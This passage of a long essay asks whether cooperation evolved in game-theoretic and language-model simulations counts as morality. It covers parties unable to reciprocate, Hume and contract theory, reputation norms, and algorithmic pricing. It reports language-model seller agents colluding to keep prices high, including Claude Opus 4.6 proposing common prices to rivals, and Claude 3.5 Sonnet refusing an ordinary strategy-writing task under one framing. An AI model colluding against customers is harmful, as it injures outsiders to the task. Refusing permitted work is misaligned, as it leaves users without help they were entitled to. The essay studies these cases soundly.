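| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
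| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance differences in who is in them. Some groups of four consist entirely of collective players, who do well enough that others copy them, while groups of 64 all have a similar mix of players. In the public goods game, contributors also get less back in larger groups. The experimenters doubled every contribution whatever the group's size, so giving one unit returned half a unit to the giver in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

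GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies made up 65% of the population in the public goods game with groups of 64, and 80% in the collective risk game. But it was the most cooperative model in Zúñiga Bolívar's study, where its aggressive strategies hardly ever won from an equal start with the plainest prompt. Both results are consistent with the model following uncooperative instructions very strictly. Over 1,000 rounds against one opponent, constant defection provokes retaliation and earns about 1 point a round. In a large anonymous group, nobody can single out the defector, so constant defection does well.

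Cooperative instructions did not always lead to high welfare either. In groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's collective strategies, welfare in the common pool game reached only 50%.

### Recalled or evolved

The language models produced reciprocal strategies before any selection took place, so selection could spread or remove reciprocity but did not have to create it. Willis and colleagues found in 2025 that both cooperative and neutral strategies tended to start by cooperating and then roughly follow Tit for Tat. They suspect that the training meant to align models with human values also made them inclined to cooperate. In the donor game, the first-generation examples from all three models already gave more to recipients who had been generous.

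Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory cannot explain their results, because older literature contains no matches between language models, chance decided how long each match lasted, and models presumably trained on the same literature played very differently. These are good reasons to think that the models did not replay stored matches. But the literature also contains general advice, such as defecting when a game will probably end soon, and a model could apply that advice to a new opponent. Differences in training could lead two models to apply it differently.

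One of Gemini's rare cooperative moves in the 75% tournament shows recall directly. In its written explanation, Gemini miscalculated the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.3, then recommended Tit for Tat because it "has proven to be highly effective in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios". Payne and Alloui-Cros cite the arithmetic error as evidence that the written reasoning shapes the move. That seems plausible, and if so, what the model had read about Tit for Tat shaped the move too.

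The experiments with written strategies included a test that disguised the game. The model read a description, free of game-theory terms, of a situation with the same structure, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and wrote a general strategy for it. It then received the rules of the game and adapted the strategy to them. The table shows how often aggressive players won in the runs without noise when the prompt described the game openly and when it was disguised.

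| Model | Four of each, open | Four of each, disguised | Eight aggressive, open | Eight aggressive, disguised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 13% | 66% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 14% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 12% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 24% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 36% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 22% | 46% |

Disguising the game helped aggressive players with every model except GPT-4o. With the undisguised prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies defected nearly always and earned about 1 point a round from every type of opponent. With the disguised prompt, they were milder and earned 2.0 to 2.4. The disguise also made Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative strategies less reliable, and they earned 2.6 points from one another instead of 3. The models seem to write textbook strategies for the undisguised game,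 either constant defection or something close to Tit for Tat. This may explain why the disguise helped aggressive players, since constant defection is not expected to win in matches of 1,000 rounds.

The disguise was only partial, since the models learned the real rules before they finished. Willis and colleagues report that the models seemed to recognise the structure from the story alone and wrote game-theoretic strategies anyway. The story still mattered for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which often refused to write an aggressive strategy for academics deciding whether to share their findings. The researchers moved the same dilemma to commercial engineering, and the refusals stopped.

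Vallinder and Hughes point out that a game may appear more often in one model's training data than in another's, which could distort comparisons between models. A better test of evolution would disguise the game until the code is finished and start with strategies that ignore the other player's moves, so that any reciprocity would have to arise during the run.

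## Parties who cannot return a favour or a harm

Nearly every player in the simulations so far could respond to how others treated them. A cheated partner could defect in the next round, and a responder could reject a low offer. A newborn child cannot respond in these ways, and neither can a person who will be born in 2300.

### The argument

The case against relying on reciprocity to protect such parties has two premises and a conclusion:

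1. Reciprocity sustains restraint towards others because they can respond, either by helping in return or by retaliating.
2. Some parties can do neither.
3. Reciprocity therefore does nothing to sustain restraint towards them.

Suppose helping lowers the giver's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5. Two players who each help the other once both gain 4. A player who helps a party who cannot respond loses 1 and gets nothing in return.

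Suppose that everyone in a population earns 4 from other reciprocators in each generation and also meets one helpless party. Players who help it finish with 3, and the others with 4. Under the replicator dynamics, helpers fall from half of the population to about 5% in ten generations. The result would be the same if the help were worth 500 to the recipient, because the recipient's gain never reaches the helper.

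Harm works the same way. A player who seizes 1 from a victim who will take back 2 loses 1 overall, but if the victim cannot take anything back, the thief gains 1 every time.

This conclusion covers only one mechanism. It does not show that helping parties who cannot return a favour or a harm is irrational or wrong, or that no other process could favour it. These parties are also worse off than the unconditional cooperators whom Danielson's reciprocal cooperator exploits, because they have no effective move and so no change of strategy can help them. Unconditional cooperators have the power to defect, so a mutation can turn their descendants into retaliators.

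Who counts as helpless depends partly on the setting. A person who cannot climb stairs can do little for an employer on the third floor if the building has no lift, but as much as anyone else if it has one. In a simulation, the payoff table determines who is helpless, and modellers usually give every player the same moves.

### Not yet and never

| Party | Can respond now | Can respond later |
| --- | --- | --- |
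| Infants | Hardly | Usually, as adults |
| People with severe intellectual disabilities | Some can | Some never can |
| Animals | Some can | Mostly no more than now |
| Future generations | No | Not to anyone alive today |
| Strangers met once | Yes, on the spot | Only if they meet again |

Infants cannot return a favour now, but they may do so later. If an infant will one day return help worth 5 with probability p, helping it at a loss of 1 benefits the giver on average when p is above 1/5. A healthy child in a settled village is more likely to meet this condition than a sick child, so the condition favours the infants who need help least.

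Most disabled people can return favours and harms. The difficult case is lifelong and severe intellectual disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* reports that philosophers have treated cognitive disability as a "limit case" for theories that base justice on a contract.

Animals differ in how much they have to bargain with. Philipps describes large predatory fish that let small fish clean their teeth in their "home port" but would eat the same small fish elsewhere, because they recognise the place rather than the individual fish. A farm hen has less to bargain with, since the farmer can take her eggs without her agreement.

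Future generations differ from all the other parties because their weakness doesn't come from a lack of ability. People in 2300 may be far more powerful than anyone today, but they can't reward or punish us because they can't affect the past. Strangers are the easiest case, since they could return a favour or a harm if we met them again.

### Justice among equals

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He concluded that the laws of humanity would bind us to give them "gentle usage", but that we would not be bound by justice towards them and they could not own property. Rules of property are useful between parties who can threaten each other's possessions, but in this case one side could take whatever it wanted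 without any inconvenience.

Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* (1980) that Hume's creatures are rational enough to obey, to give up their possessions and to resent their inferior status. They have no effective way of acting on that resentment, so they have no part in the conventions that create rights.

Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that humanity, in Hume's sense, would help protect parties who cannot return a favour or a harm, but not enough. On Hume's account, people can feel for any creature that suffers, but they mostly act for those close to them, and failing to help anyone else is not a vice. Humanity also leaves the inequality of power in place and does not require the strong to protect any interest of the weak that conflicts with their own.

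Even willing helpers may get it wrong. Zagorac takes an example from the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which a spaceship crew finds rational beings whose planet faces ecological disaster. The beings understand the danger but refuse to leave. The crew moves them by force to an equally good planet, convinced that this is for the best.

Interpreters disagree about whom Hume meant to exclude from justice. His own example was animals. He wrote that Europeans had been "tempted to imagine" themselves as far above American Indians as humans are above animals, and that women can commonly break the confederacy of men against them. People may therefore exclude others because they misjudge how much power those others have. Zagorac notes that who is excluded can also change, because a group that finds a way to make its resentment felt can press for new conventions.

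Humans could also be the weaker party. Zagorac reports an argument by the political philosopher Brian Barry that, on Hume's position, justice would lapse at once if we met a species with far more advanced technology, even among humans. This is presumably because rules of property are of little use to people whose possessions someone else can take at will. Few people would accept that they could rob their neighbours because a stronger species had arrived, so the example counts against making justice depend on power.

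In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepts that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. He limits what bargainers may do to one another before they reach an agreement, but that limit protects only people with whom one hopes to cooperate.

Eggers explains in *A challenge to contractarianism* that Gauthier's agreement is purely hypothetical, so infants and animals are not excluded merely because they cannot sign contracts. But even a hypothetical bargainer needs something to offer, and the helpless are excluded because they have nothing. The lecture notes *Contractualism on animals* set out a similar result, in which rational agents with no prior moral beliefs about animals would not agree to give animals basic rights.

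Allen Buchanan's 1990 article "Justice as Reciprocity Versus Subject-Centered Justice" distinguishes two views of who has claims of justice. If justice is reciprocity, only those who can contribute to cooperation have such claims. If it is subject-centred, claims rest on features of the individual, such as needs, regardless of what that individual can do for others. A simulation that selects on score alone can represent only reciprocity. Designers can include subject-centred claims only by adding them to the fitness measure, as Finocchiaro and Mathias added mutual cooperation to theirs.

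Martha Nussbaum made this objection in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). Part of it, as Zagorac summarises it, is that criteria like Hume's exclude people with disabilities, women and animals. Nussbaum also argued that social contract theories confuse the question of who draws up the principles with the question of whom they are for. Others might still have to bargain on behalf of someone who cannot.

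Nussbaum's main target was John Rawls, who did not base justice purely on reciprocity. He held that we owe justice to those capable of a sense of justice, and a person can have that capacity without any power to retaliate. She objected to that condition too, because some people with severe intellectual disabilities do not meet it.

### Relatives, guardians and insurance

Kin selection favours helping some relatives who cannot repay the help, because relatives tend to carry the same genes. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when rb > c, where r is the relatedness of giver and recipient, b the benefit and c the cost. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, r must be above 1/5, which includes children and siblings (1/2) and grandchildren, nephews and nieces (1/4), but not cousins (1/8).

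In the rule, b measures reproduction rather than welfare, so a gift that keeps a child alive and comfortable but leads to no further descendants has a b of zero. Taken strictly, kin selection therefore does not favour care for a severely disabled child who will never have children, although parents do care for such children.

One explanation is that care for those who can repay it spills over to those who cannot, because selection shapes fairly coarse dispositions. Suppose helping takes one point from a player, and one in ten of those who need help can never repay it. A player who helps everyone then loses 0.1 points per encounter compared with one who turns away those who can't repay, so identifying them is worthwhile only if it uses less than 0.1 points per encounter. The universal agents of Zhou and colleagues may have gained in this way from not judging others. But spillover best protects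 those whose inability to repay is hard to detect, and an infant's or a hen's is obvious.

Guardians can respond on someone else's behalf. If a neighbour feeds my child, I can return the favour, and if he hurts my child, I can retaliate, so he has the same incentives as when he deals with me. This protects only those with a guardian who is able and willing to act, and reciprocity does not explain why the guardian cares. A farmer who retaliates against thieves protects his hens from them, but not from himself.

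In *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, Beaudry similarly argues that recent attempts to bring people with severe intellectual disabilities into the social contract either fail to give them a robust moral status or make that status "merely derivative or contingent".

Insurance can protect people who have no powerful guardian. Anyone may have an accident or grow frail, so a group can agree to look after members who become helpless. Suppose 10% of members become helpless each year, and each receives help that is worth 5 to them and takes 1 from the others. An advance contribution of 0.1 from every member covers this help, and joining benefits anyone whose own risk is above 2%.

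People who know that their risk is lower would stay out of the agreement. More seriously, it excludes people born severely disabled, who were never able to join, and animals such as hens, since no member risks becoming one. A philosopher can extend the scheme by imagining that everyone chooses before knowing who they will be, but that ignorance is a moral assumption rather than a condition that arises through selection. The agreement also needs enforcement, because once some members are helpless, each healthy member gains by refusing to contribute, and only the other healthy members can punish that.

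### Reputation and what it counts

Reputation can reward a gift that the recipient will never return. Through indirect reciprocity, as in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, a helper may later receive help from someone who saw or heard of the gift. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998), Nowak and Sigmund gave the condition. If q is the probability of knowing a recipient's image, meaning their record of helping, cooperation can be stable only when q exceeds c/b. Put differently, the chance of a reward times its benefit must exceed the cost:

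qb > c.

The threshold is one chance in five when the benefit is 5 and the cost is 1. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment by Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski in which giving cost a Swiss student 2 francs and brought another student 4, which raises the threshold to one half. Eight groups of ten students could see one another's past choices, and the rules prevented direct repayment. In such experiments, people reward those who have been generous to others. But every student could give as well as receive, so none of them was like Hume's creatures.

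When the recipient is helpless, q is the chance that someone knows about the gift and thinks better of the giver because of it. Suppose that others know about half of all gifts and that a good reputation brings help worth 5 from those who know. The table shows how much a player gains or loses by helping a helpless party instead of refusing.

| What observers think | Reward gained or lost | Cost of helping | Net effect |
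| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helping the helpless earns a good name | +2.5 | −1 | +1.5 |
| It makes no difference | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Helping the helpless loses a good name | −2.5 | −1 | −3.5 |

If some observers approve and the rest are indifferent, helping is worthwhile only when more than 40% approve. Reputation therefore protects the helpless only where the prevailing norm is to judge people by how they treat the helpless.

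*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* divides a social norm into an action rule, which tells players how to treat people with a given reputation, and an assessment rule, which determines how each act changes a reputation. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) presents an evolutionary model in which selection and mutation led to a norm that gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a person with a bad reputation, and a good one to anyone who refuses. Under this norm, if observers record a failure to help without asking whether the person was able to, people who cannot help acquire bad reputations, and so does anyone who then helps them.

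Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated 10,000 agents whose score became 1 after they helped and −1 after they refused. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 2. When the program assigned recipients at random, agents helped in about 52% of encounters. When they could look for a recipient with a positive score, they helped in 96%, and the average score of those they helped rose from −0.13 to 0.92.

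In some runs, Roberts made 10% of agents unable to help, whatever their strategy. Such an agent's score falls to −1 the first time it is due to give. From then on, agents who choose their recipients choose it only if they find nobody better, and even then only unconditional givers would help it. The system worked well for those who could give, with cooperation under partner choice at 81% out of a possible 90%.

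Agents unable to help can even stabilise cooperation among the rest. Roberts found that adding them to the version with random assignment raised cooperation. The idea appears in earlier models, such as the one in *Evolution of cooperation between individuals* (Lotem, Fishman and Stone, 1999). This is probably because unconditional givers keep losing points on recipients who never give, which stops them from displacing the players who discriminate. Hourigan and Eck's permanent defectors similarly stabilised retaliation, but the agents who go without help in Roberts's model did not choose to withhold it.

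A community could adopt a different assessment rule, one that excuses people who cannot help and credits those who look after them. If enough people follow it, each of them does better by helping, as the first row of the table shows. But indifference can sustain itself just as well, and the condition qb > c does not favour one norm over the other. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* notes that it is not obvious what counts as good behaviour, and that social norms exist everywhere but are largely specific to a culture.

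Even a generous norm affects only conduct that others learn about while the giver is alive to benefit. Neighbours who admire planting can reward people who plant forests for their great-grandchildren. But the norm has no effect on how a patient in a closed ward or an animal in a windowless shed is treated if nobody outside ever hears of it, because q is then zero.

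## Whether evolved cooperation is morality

A norm of ignoring the helpless can be as stable as a norm of looking after them, but most people would call only the second moral. Critics similarly doubt whether the cooperation that evolves in simulated games counts as morality.

Whether evolved cooperation is morality depends partly on what "morality" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* separates two senses of the word. The empirical sense covers facts about people, such as their habit of judging conduct, feelings of sympathy and guilt, and intuitions about fairness. Scientists can ask how these arose. The normative sense covers how people ought to live. The objections about motive and judgement concern the empirical sense, while those about outsiders and justification concern the normative one.

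### Motive

If a repeated prisoner's dilemma is likely enough to continue, a player who cares only about its own points will cooperate with Tit for Tat. Someone watching the game could not tell this player from one who cares about its partner. This is why Danielson turned to games played only once. According to Philipps, he thought cooperation in repeated games was ultimately selfish.

Philipps accepted the single game as a test but not the restriction on the word "morality". He called reciprocity one of the biological roots of morality, though he agreed that modern morality no longer reduces to it. Danielson himself later used the word more loosely, counting even Tit for Tat as a feasible moral norm in his encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality*.

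Moving to a single game doesn't fully answer Danielson's worry either. His robots cooperate even when there will be no later round, but he defended them by showing that they outscore amoral rivals. If cooperating for gain is not moral, it is unclear why adopting a cooperative disposition for gain should be moral.

The best reply to the objection distinguishes fitness from motive. Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it raises the reproductive fitness of others and lowers the individual's own, whatever the individual intends. Psychological altruism means deliberately benefiting others for their own sake. A mother who feeds her child out of love is a psychological altruist, although kin selection may explain why mothers love their children. Even if a disposition spread because it increased fitness, that does not show that those who have it are thinking about fitness.

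The philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of how morality evolved begins with this kind of case. In the encyclopedia's summary, early human ancestors lived in mixed groups where the weak did better by forming coalitions, but they could not work out the advantage of each alliance. An individual that cared about its allies could do well without calculating those advantages.

Axelrod's evolved players have neither selfish nor unselfish motives. A string that encodes Tit for Tat cooperates on the first move even in a game that is certain to end after one round, because it contains no estimate of how long the game will last. Calling the string selfish confuses it with the rule that selected it.

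The objection has more force against players that do adjust to their prospects, and shortening the game is a simple way to look for them. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating when matches became very short, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating. Gemini behaved as a player interested only in points would. GPT-4o mini's continued cooperation could reflect either a kinder disposition or a failure to understand the game.

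### Judgement

Richard Joyce, Kitcher and other philosophers hold that even sincere kindness isn't enough for morality, which also requires judgements about how one ought to behave and the ability to be moved by them. The encyclopedia calls this ability normative guidance, and says that without moral judgement, sympathy and altruism seem to belong only to "proto-morality". The difference matters when someone doesn't feel like helping, because a person who thinks she ought to help may do so anyway, while a person with sympathy alone will do nothing.

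Many writers use "morality" more loosely, for any kind or helpful behaviour, so this disagreement is partly about words. It is also about what the simulations explain. The capacity for moral judgement may be an adaptation that helped our ancestors cooperate, or it may be a by-product of general intelligence. If it is a by-product, a simulation of cooperation could be accurate without explaining where moral judgement came from.

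Reputation models come closer to morality than the repeated prisoner's dilemma does, because bystanders in them label acts good or bad. But each player judges others by a fixed assessment rule and chooses its own acts by a separate action rule, so it never refrains from an act because it has judged that act wrong. Danielson's transparent agents respond to another player's rule rather than its behaviour. Philipps thought it no coincidence that such responses look moral, since the tradition of Thomasius and Kant held that morality concerns inner conduct and law concerns outer conduct.

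Functionalists reply that we should look at what an agent's dispositions do, without first settling what goes on inside it. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) sets aside the question of whether machines could be genuinely ethical and aims for agents that act as if they were. Yale Scientific describes the ethicist Wendell Wallach's notion of functional morality as the ability to make moral judgements when choosing a course of action without direct instructions from people. The designers of a care robot can program its response to a patient who refuses medication if they foresee the situation, but the robot needs functional morality for situations they do not foresee.

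This standard is stricter than it sounds. Axelrod's players respond only to the last three rounds of moves, so they cannot detect that a move hurts someone outside the game or that a partner was forced to defect. A functionalist can therefore reject them as moral agents without asking whether they have minds.

### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

In Philipps's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the sheriff is sure the two prisoners committed a robbery. If he is right, their cooperation helps them escape punishment, and their victim would much prefer that they defect on each other.

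A price agreement between sellers has the same structure. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) model two sellers, each of which sells less when it raises its own price and more when its rival does. Suppose, for example, that each unit costs 2 to make, that a seller charging p against a rival charging q sells 14 − 2p + q units, and that each seller can charge only 6 or 8.

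| | Rival charges 8 | Rival charges 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Seller charges 8** | 36, 36 | 24, 40 |
| **Seller charges 6** | 40, 24 | 32, 32 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 8 counts as cooperation. Two sellers can keep the price at 8 by each threatening to charge 6 forever once either undercuts, provided the chance of another round is at least (40 − 36)/(40 − 32) = 1/2. Together they earn 8 more than they would by charging 6. Their customers lose 28, of which 24 comes from paying more for the twelve units they still buy and 4 from no longer buying the other four.

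Danielson's encyclopedia entry describes the rational choice in a social dilemma as morally defective "because it is worse for all". In the pricing game, the lower price is worse for all the players. The customers are not players and appear only in the formula for sales.

Computer programs can learn this kind of cooperation without being told to collude. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied pricing programs that used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how profitable each action is in each situation. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. They typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive level, at which no seller can gain in a single round by changing its price alone.

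High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs may have failed to learn. In an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, programs with no memory, which could not have punished anyone, also kept prices high. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined how their programs responded to a price cut. The programs punished it for a limited time, then gradually returned to the old prices. The same pattern of retaliation followed by forgiveness makes generous reciprocators successful in the noisy prisoner's dilemma. The programs typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn it.

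Language models need far fewer rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The instructions asked each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. One version repeated that profit was the goal, and the other added that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level under both versions. Under the first, profits came close to what a single owner of both firms could have earned. The researchers report similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

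Fish and colleagues also tested why prices stayed high. Before each round, an agent reads the plans it wrote in the previous round. The researchers restarted finished runs from early rounds, replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. The same method could help with the objection about judgement. If inserting a sentence about what is fair to customers changed the price, that would be some evidence that a written moral judgement can guide the agent's conduct.

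Keppo and colleagues tested how easily such collusion breaks down, using agents based on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed a "patient" agent to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient, one a smaller model | 21% |
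| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion depended on a long horizon, on being able to see what rivals did, and mostly on having few players. These conditions also help reciprocity in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the same mechanism can sustain either a friendship or a cartel.

The set-up also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents that saw the full price history and set a price every round could keep prices high even when selling identical goods. When pairs instead received summaries and chose a range of prices with probabilities every 25 rounds, their prices moved toward the competitive level.

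Agents also reach open agreements. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a report by the company Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model sellers that chose quantities instead of prices divided the market among themselves.

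These studies show that reciprocity can harm outsiders while benefiting partners, but not how often selection would produce cartels, because none of the agents evolved in a population. The pricing programs learned by trial and error, and the language models followed instructions to seek profit.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as cooperation between AI agents "in an undesired manner". On this definition, whether cooperation counts as collusion depends on whose wishes are considered, and the sellers and their customers want different things.

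### Morality as cooperation

Unlike these critics, the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry holds that morality is a set of solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation in social life. Different problems produce different parts of morality, such as duties to family, the duty to return favours, and fairness in dividing disputed goods. Simulations pose simplified versions of some of these problems, so a strategy that solves one is an example of what Curry means by morality, or at least a simple model of it.

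The view accounts for the variety of moral rules better than a single principle would, and it explains why so many of them concern promises, loyalty and sharing. But it has difficulty with cartels, which also solve a problem of cooperation. The forum post *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, which develops a similar idea for groups of self-interested agents, counts an action as cooperative if it benefits agents "within the group", which leaves open what the group may do to everyone else.

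A defender of the view can answer that the sellers cooperate in a small game but defect in a larger one that includes their customers. In the example, the customers' loss of 28 is more than three times the sellers' gain, so an agreement to charge 6 in return for a payment from the customers could leave everyone better off. This is a good answer, but it doesn't explain why the larger game is the one that counts. If the customers can boycott the sellers or pass laws against them, the sellers have a selfish reason to include the customers. They have no such reason to include outsiders who can't respond, so in that case the boundary of the group has to come from a moral claim about who matters.

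### Explaining a norm and justifying it

Even if a simulation explained exactly how a norm spread, it would not follow that anyone ought to obey it. According to the encyclopedia, there is no simple way to get from a scientific explanation of moral behaviour to a conclusion about what is right. For example, natural selection may have given people a tendency to favour their relatives, and this tendency may have shaped norms that put family first. Whether people really have stricter duties to relatives is a separate question. Some writers have appealed to evolution to justify free-market capitalism or male dominance, but they too draw a moral conclusion from a scientific explanation without defending the inference.

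A norm is not justified just because it evolves often. In Alexander and Skyrms's simulations, the share of populations that reached equal division varied with the size of the coins, which has no bearing on whether an equal split is fair.

The gap matters more because many arrangements are stable. If the sellers in the pricing example were not restricted to two prices, sufficiently patient sellers could sustain any common price above 6 and below 10, since each would earn more than 32. That range includes 9, which is worse than 8 for both sellers and customers. Some of the agents in Fish and colleagues' study did charge more than the most profitable price. Bichler and colleagues therefore call the theory of repeated games "an existence theory, not a selection theory".

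We need another standard to rank the possibilities, and reasonable standards give different rankings. The table compares three prices. The customers' gain is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay.

| Price both sellers charge | Sellers' profit | Customers' gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 72 | 36 | 108 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| 2 | 0 | 144 | 144 |

A price of 8 is best for the sellers, 6 divides the total equally between sellers and customers, and 2 makes the total largest. Selfish sellers would not keep to a price of 2, because either one could earn more by raising its own. A simulation of the sellers alone could show which prices are sustainable and perhaps which are most likely, but not which of these three standards to use.

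Philipps addresses this gap by proposing that bred rules should pass an independent moral test as well as a competition. He notes that rules may cooperate "at the expense of third parties". The competition still gives evolutionary results a limited role in ethics, because it rules out norms that would collapse as soon as people tried to live by them.

An outside test is hard to find. Philipps considered Kant's categorical imperative, which Kant sometimes presents as a demand for practical consistency. Kant argued that if every trustee kept the money left with him, the practice of leaving deposits could not exist. Hegel asked what contradiction there would be in a world without deposits. Philipps pointed out that the same question applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners who both defect get longer sentences than two who cooperate, which is worse for them but not inconsistent.

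Designers can avoid the search by choosing a standard and building it into the score. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) reviews work in which learning agents in social dilemmas are given rewards based on classical moral frameworks. In the pricing example, an agent rewarded for total welfare would have a reason to lower its price, because its score would include the customers' gains. Such agents may behave better, but they are weaker evidence that morality evolves without help, because their moral content comes from the designers.

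### Which objections apply to which simulations

The objections about motive and judgement depend on what kind of player a simulation contains.

| Kind of player | Motive | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bred strategies, as in Axelrod's 1987 runs | None, selfish or unselfish | None |
| Danielson's transparent agents | No later gain, but defended by their score | Respond to others' rules |
| Players in reputation models | None, though helping pays through reputation | Label others' acts by a fixed rule |
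| Learning programs that set prices | Their own profit, by design | None |
| Language-model agents | Partly set by their instructions | Can write moral judgements, which may or may not guide them |

The objection about outsiders applies when an action affects someone who can't act in the game. It is strongest for pricing, where a formula represents the customers. It is weakest for simulated worlds such as Spronck and Berendsen's, where thieves and their victims are the same kind of agent and the victims could evolve a response. Most two-player games are in between. They leave out everyone else, so they can't show whether the players' cooperation would harm third parties.

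The objection about justification applies to any use of a simulation to establish what is right, but not to Skyrms's suggestion that simulations might begin to explain where our concept of justice comes from, because that is a claim about morality in the empirical sense. Researchers who select directly for a moral standard have to justify that standard, and the success of the evolved agents does not justify it.

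### The machine ethicists' assessment

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published an early survey of artificial moral agents in 2000. Allen, a philosopher of mind, told an interviewer for Austria's defence ministry, the BMLV (2010), that he had begun by asking whether ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed. The three authors wrote that designers need machines intelligent enough to "assess the effects of their actions on sentient beings and act accordingly". They also doubted that acting like a human would be good enough, since humans often act immorally.

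Danielson quotes the goal in his encyclopedia entry and concedes that no system of cooperating programs at the time could understand harm to people. He thought the two fields were converging. But agents from the repeated prisoner's dilemma fall far short of the survey's standard, because they respond to moves and scores, which don't show how an action affects anyone.

In their book *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen later distinguished top-down approaches, which give a machine a theory or a set of rules, from bottom-up ones. In a bottom-up approach, according to a passage quoted by Skills4Good AI, the machine explores and is "rewarded for behavior that is morally praiseworthy", with childhood as one model. Simulated evolution is a bottom-up method, but Axelrod's simulations rewarded strategies for scoring points, not for praiseworthy behaviour. Breeding for praiseworthy behaviour would require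 someone to decide what deserves praise, which amounts to Philipps's independent test.

Wallach and Allen also described a hybrid of the two approaches, and *Learning Machine Morality* favours one. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* proposes an agent that learns from data on typical human behaviour to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral, and suggests evolving neural networks as a suitable tool. Because the agent takes its standard from human behaviour, Allen, Varner and Zinser's doubt about using human conduct as a model applies to it.

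Gudmunsen (2025), in a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, is more hopeful about evolution. He argues that artificial agents normally aren't moral agents because they are not both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons, and that letting them evolve is the most promising way to give them both qualities. He expects such agents to respond to some moral reasons even if they aren't quite moral agents. Selection would produce this responsiveness only in an environment that rewards it, and in most of the games so far, agents could respond only to another player's moves.

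## Whether evolved strategies work outside their game

An agent that responds only to moves needs someone else to define those moves. A fixed game does this for its players, and it also sets a payoff for every outcome, identifies each player's partner and determines which moves count as defection. Tit for Tat can't work without the list of moves, an identified partner and a clear reading of what that partner did. It doesn't use the payoffs, but anyone who recommends it has to know them.

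### Tit for Tat in the trenches

In his 1984 book, Axelrod used Tit for Tat to explain the informal truces between enemy soldiers on the Western Front in the First World War. In some places both sides held their fire at mealtimes or treated certain areas as safe, despite constant pressure from senior commanders to fight. He took the facts from a 1980 history by Ashworth, which draws on letters, archives and interviews with veterans. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) compares the model with that history in detail. The comparison shows that the soldiers had to work out for themselves things that a game specifies for its players, such as the available moves.

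Tit for Tat has two moves and answers a defection with an equal one. Soldiers could shell, raid or tunnel, each a little or a lot, and they typically answered a breach of a truce with something three times as strong. If both sides do that, one shell brings three in reply, then nine, then 27, so the soldiers had to develop ways of damping the exchange, which Tit for Tat lacks.

The soldiers' payoffs also had to be inferred. Axelrod's argument that their situation was a prisoner's dilemma is brief and informal, and some scholars reject it. Payoffs also varied between units. Elite units had different attitudes and incentives, so truces arose overwhelmingly between non-elite units. Payoffs could change over time too. Soldiers came to see keeping a truce as a moral matter, and Axelrod accepted that a game theorist would most easily represent this by changing the payoffs, which might make it a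 different game.

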